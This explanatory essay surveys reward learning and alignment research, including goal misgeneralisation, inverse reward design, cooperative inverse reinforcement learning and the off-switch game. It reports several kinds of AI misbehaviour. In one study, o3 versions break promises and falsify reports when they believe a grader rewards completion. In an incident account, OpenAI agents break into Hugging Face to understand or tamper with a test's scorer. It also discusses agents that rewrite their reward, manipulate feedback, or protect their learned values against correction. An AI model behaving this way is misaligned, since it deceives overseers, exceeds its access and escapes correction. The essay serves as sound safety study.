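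Turner's argument shows that a trained agent need not aim at reward, but it's less convincing as a prediction that none will. He expects some agents to value reward as a secondary aim. He also accepts that training on many different tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, and says that he hasn't analysed what happens when the training starts from a language model. That gap matters because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders. It may therefore be able to reason about them from the start, and further training could strengthen that reasoning.

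### Goals that generalise wrongly

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

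The reward was exactly right in every training level, so a better reward model wouldn't have helped. The agent had learned to pursue something that always accompanied the reward, as we would expect from Turner's second point. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Its training hadn't shown whether the colour or the shape mattered, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

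Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary, and a developer who doesn't know what an assistant has mistaken for its goal can't be sure of varying the right one.

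### Models that track their graders

These game-playing agents had no knowledge of reward functions, so they are weak evidence about whether a language model might aim at its grader's approval. Testing that requires cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed.

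The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on invented documents that implied its automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that implied the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. The documents set the two authorities against each other because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants it too.

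Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
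|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result. The researchers also measured how much beliefs about the grader affected harmless choices of coding style. The grader's influence grew during the run on average across 14 evaluations, though on some the growth was small or uncertain.

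Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. After such training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. That result fits the view that a reward can reinforce much more than the action that earned it.

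This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader wants, but it doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward.

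An incident in July 2026 raised the same question outside training. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they did it to steal solutions to the test. The evaluation organisation METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scorer worked.

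Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents gave this reason most often, and that they hoped to trick the scorer or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents clearly paid close attention to how they would be scored, but the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. It may also pursue a passing score because it takes that to be the task. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how such motives arise from training.

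### A goal that the agent consults

Some agents consult the reward model every time they act. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe one that works like this:

1. A model of the environment predicts which states each possible sequence of actions would lead to.
2. The reward model scores every predicted step, and the planner adds up the scores.
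3. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

The planner therefore looks for the actions that maximise

*r̂*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r̂*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r̂*(*s*_H, *a*_H)

where *s*₀ is the current state, the later states are predictions, and *H* is how many steps ahead it looks.

When an agent plans with the reward model, correcting the model changes the agent's behaviour at once. In the earlier example, a faulty reward model gave 7 for handing in Ana's report unchecked and 6.65 for checking it first. If Ana gets the 7 corrected to 5, a planner starts checking its reports immediately. A policy trained with the old scores as a signal keeps handing in unchecked reports until somebody retrains it.

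Because a planner searches for high scores, it is also good at finding the reward model's mistakes. Reddy and colleagues use this to find mistakes before the agent acts in the real environment. Their method generates action sequences with very high or very low predicted rewards, unfamiliar sequences, and sequences on which several reward models disagree. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models learn from the labels. To keep the sequences realistic, the method penalises those that are unlikely under the environment model.

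In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, simulated users supplied all the labels, and a real person might find it hard to judge an imagined scene. An environment model trained only on random behaviour may also predict skilled behaviour badly.

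An agent that plans does not necessarily pursue the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* points out that many planning agents judge their plans by a learned value function, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. It gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to value other things and don't want to become addicted. Some people take medicine that makes a drug less rewarding. This is sensible for the person, but an AI system that protected its learned values in the same way would be hard for its developers to correct.

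### Gaining by influencing the lesson

An agent that plans for future reward may have a reason to change how that reward is calculated. Suppose Ana's assistant could rewrite its reward model so that every step scored 100. If it judged plans by the rewards it would eventually receive, it would rate this plan highly. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy in which the agent judges predicted futures by its current reward function. Under that function, a future with high scores but no groceries earns no reward, so the assistant gains nothing by rewriting the model.

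This works less well for an agent that is still learning its reward, because its current reward function is unfinished. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 by a banker's standards, and being a doctor, which is harder, is worth 1 by a doctor's. The child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine. A child who wants the highest final reward will ask the mother, and will learn nothing because the child already knew what each parent would say.

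The child would ask the mother even if doing so took away 2 points, because asking her would still give 8, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet by the standards of either career, the child would lose those 2 points and gain nothing in return.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet. It is **unriggable** if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that feedback reveals the reward function but can't change it. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which conditions hold:

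| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to get a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the expected reward function hasn't changed. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

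An uninfluenceable learning process removes the incentive. Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on the feedback the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy. Ana's assistant then couldn't improve its score by flattering her, because flattery wouldn't change what she would have said under that policy. But somebody has to estimate what she would have said, and an error in that estimate makes the reward wrong.

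The incentive exists only for an agent that takes its future learning into account, which a policy merely shaped by training may not do. Even then, continued training on feedback that the policy has influenced can reinforce manipulation that happens to work.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can avoid some of these problems by having the agent treat its reward as evidence of what she wants. **Inverse reward design** does this for a hand-written reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes using Bayesian inference to work out which utility functions the designer might have had in mind, given the reward she wrote and the setting she wrote it for. The main assumption is that she chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in that setting, though the same reward may be a poor guide in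 other settings.

Suppose Ana gives her assistant 1 point for every pound it saves, and tests this in shops where all the food is fresh. Later the assistant finds a shop that sells stale food for £10 less. If the reward is taken literally, buying the stale food earns 10 points.

An assistant that uses inverse reward design might start out thinking it equally likely that Ana cares about freshness and that she doesn't. If she doesn't, the stale food is worth 10 to her, and if she does, it's worth −30. Her reward would have worked equally well in the original shops either way, so it provides no evidence about whether she cares. The expected value of the stale food is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so the assistant doesn't buy it.

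The conclusion changes if one of the original shops also sold the stale food, and Ana considered a penalty that would have stopped the assistant from buying it but left it out. Under the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use, with β at 0.1, she would leave out the penalty 73% of the time if she didn't care about freshness, but only 5% of the time if she did. Because she left it out, the probability that she doesn't care rises to 94%. The stale food now has an expected value of about 7.6, so the assistant buys it.

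### Learning together

**Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning**, or CIRL, extends this idea to everything the principal does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that the robot never sees the reward and may still be unsure at the end how well it did. In ordinary reward modelling, by contrast, the agent receives a score based on the feedback.

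*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has a reason to act informatively, because a robot that understands her is more useful. Suppose Ana wants either healthy dinners or indulgent ones, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. Tonight she chooses her own dinner, and then the assistant orders five more from a shop that sells only salads and burgers:

| Dinner | Value if Ana wants healthy food | Value if she wants indulgent food |
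|---|---|---|
| Curry | 6 | 6 |
| Salad | 5 | 0 |
| Burger | 0 | 5 |

If Ana wants healthy food but considers only tonight, she will pick the curry. The assistant would learn nothing from that choice and would have an even chance of ordering the right kind of food afterwards, so her expected total would be 6 + 5 × 2.5 = 18.5. If she picks the salad instead, the assistant can order five more, for a total of 5 + 5 × 5 = 30. She gets 1 point less tonight, but expects 12.5 more from the five later orders because the assistant has learned what she wants.

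Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for a person acting alone isn't always best in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An algorithm that assumes the person is acting alone may misread her attempts to teach it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation examines a related problem in which the person's actions serve only as messages. An agent that reads the messages correctly can learn as well as possible, but one that expects a different code from the one she uses can do arbitrarily badly.

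### The off switch

The best-known argument for keeping an agent uncertain comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. It has three options:

- act at once, which gives the person *U*
- switch itself off, which gives her 0
- tell her its plan and let her decide, which gives *U* if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off

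Suppose Ana's assistant wants to cancel her broadband contract and sign up with a new provider. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the assistant asks Ana and she never makes mistakes, she allows the switch when it's good and stops it when it's bad. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4.8 more, which is the expected harm she prevents.

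Now suppose Ana makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the switch is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 12 × *e* = 6 − 10.8*e*

This is more than 1.2 when *e* is below 4.8 / 10.8, or about 0.44. In this case deferring is better even if Ana is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The result depends on the assistant treating Ana's decision as information about what is good for her. If it assumed that she allowed half of all plans at random, deferring would be worth only 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and it would do better to ignore her. Uncertainty alone isn't enough because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward can use the average of the possible rewards and will behave in the same way.

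People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with essentially the same choice formula as Jeon and colleagues. With β at 0.2 in their version, Ana allows the good contract about 88% of the time and the bad one about 8%. Deferring is then worth about 4.9, still far more than acting at once.

### When the agent grows confident

As the assistant learns more about Ana, it has less reason to defer to her. The table uses the same values of 10 and −12:

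| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 − 10.8*e* | 44% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8 − 10.4*e* | 23% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 − 10.1*e* | 5.9% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 − 10.02*e* | 1.2% |

If the assistant is completely certain, it has a reason to defer to Ana only if she never makes mistakes, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

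A good assistant should often behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the assistant's confidence is justified, Ana loses little when it stops asking. But even an assistant that knows her preferences perfectly can have a reason to defer, because she may know facts about the world that it doesn't, such as that the new broadband provider is about to go bankrupt.

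Unjustified confidence is the serious problem. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the contract is good, when the evidence supports only 60%, and Ana makes mistakes 5% of the time. The assistant will act without asking, because Ana's error rate is above its threshold of 1.2%. By the correct probabilities, acting is worth 1.2 and asking is worth 6 − 10.8 × 0.05 = 5.46. Because the off switch relies on the assistant's beliefs being sound, it may fail when Ana most needs it.

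More data may not correct the mistake. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that a robot whose model of a person's preferences omits something she cares about can keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. For instance, an assistant whose model leaves out freshness can't become uncertain about it by watching Ana save money.

One reply is to give the agent a broader prior that includes the possibility that Ana cares about things it hasn't thought of. This should help, but too broad a prior would make the agent ask her about everything. Another is to keep a separate off switch that the agent can't disable, whatever it believes. That seems sensible for powerful systems, since the agent's uncertainty shouldn't be the only protection against its mistakes.

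### How far these methods have scaled

A CIRL agent has to consider many possible reward functions and how the person would act under each one. The standard solution method treats the game as a single decision problem with hidden information, in which each choice specifies what the person would do under every possible reward function. With ten possible reward functions and five actions available to the person, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, choices at each step.

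Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this. Because the person knows her own reward, an algorithm can work out her response to each possible reward separately. This reduces the computation exponentially without changing the best solution, and the algorithm can also allow for people who aren't perfectly rational. They could then solve larger problems, though these were still small compared with what a general assistant does.

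By 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley had developed AssistanceZero, which helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list, so the system used a neural network to predict the player's actions and rewards and planned with those predictions. Human players needed fewer actions to finish their houses with its help.

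This is strong evidence that computation need not limit such methods to toy problems. But Minecraft is a favourable case, because a goal is an arrangement of blocks and the researchers could train the system with simulated players. An assistant for Ana would need a prior over everything she might care about and a realistic model of how her words and actions reflect what she cares about. In 2026 developers still mostly train language models by fitting one reward model and treating its scores as correct.
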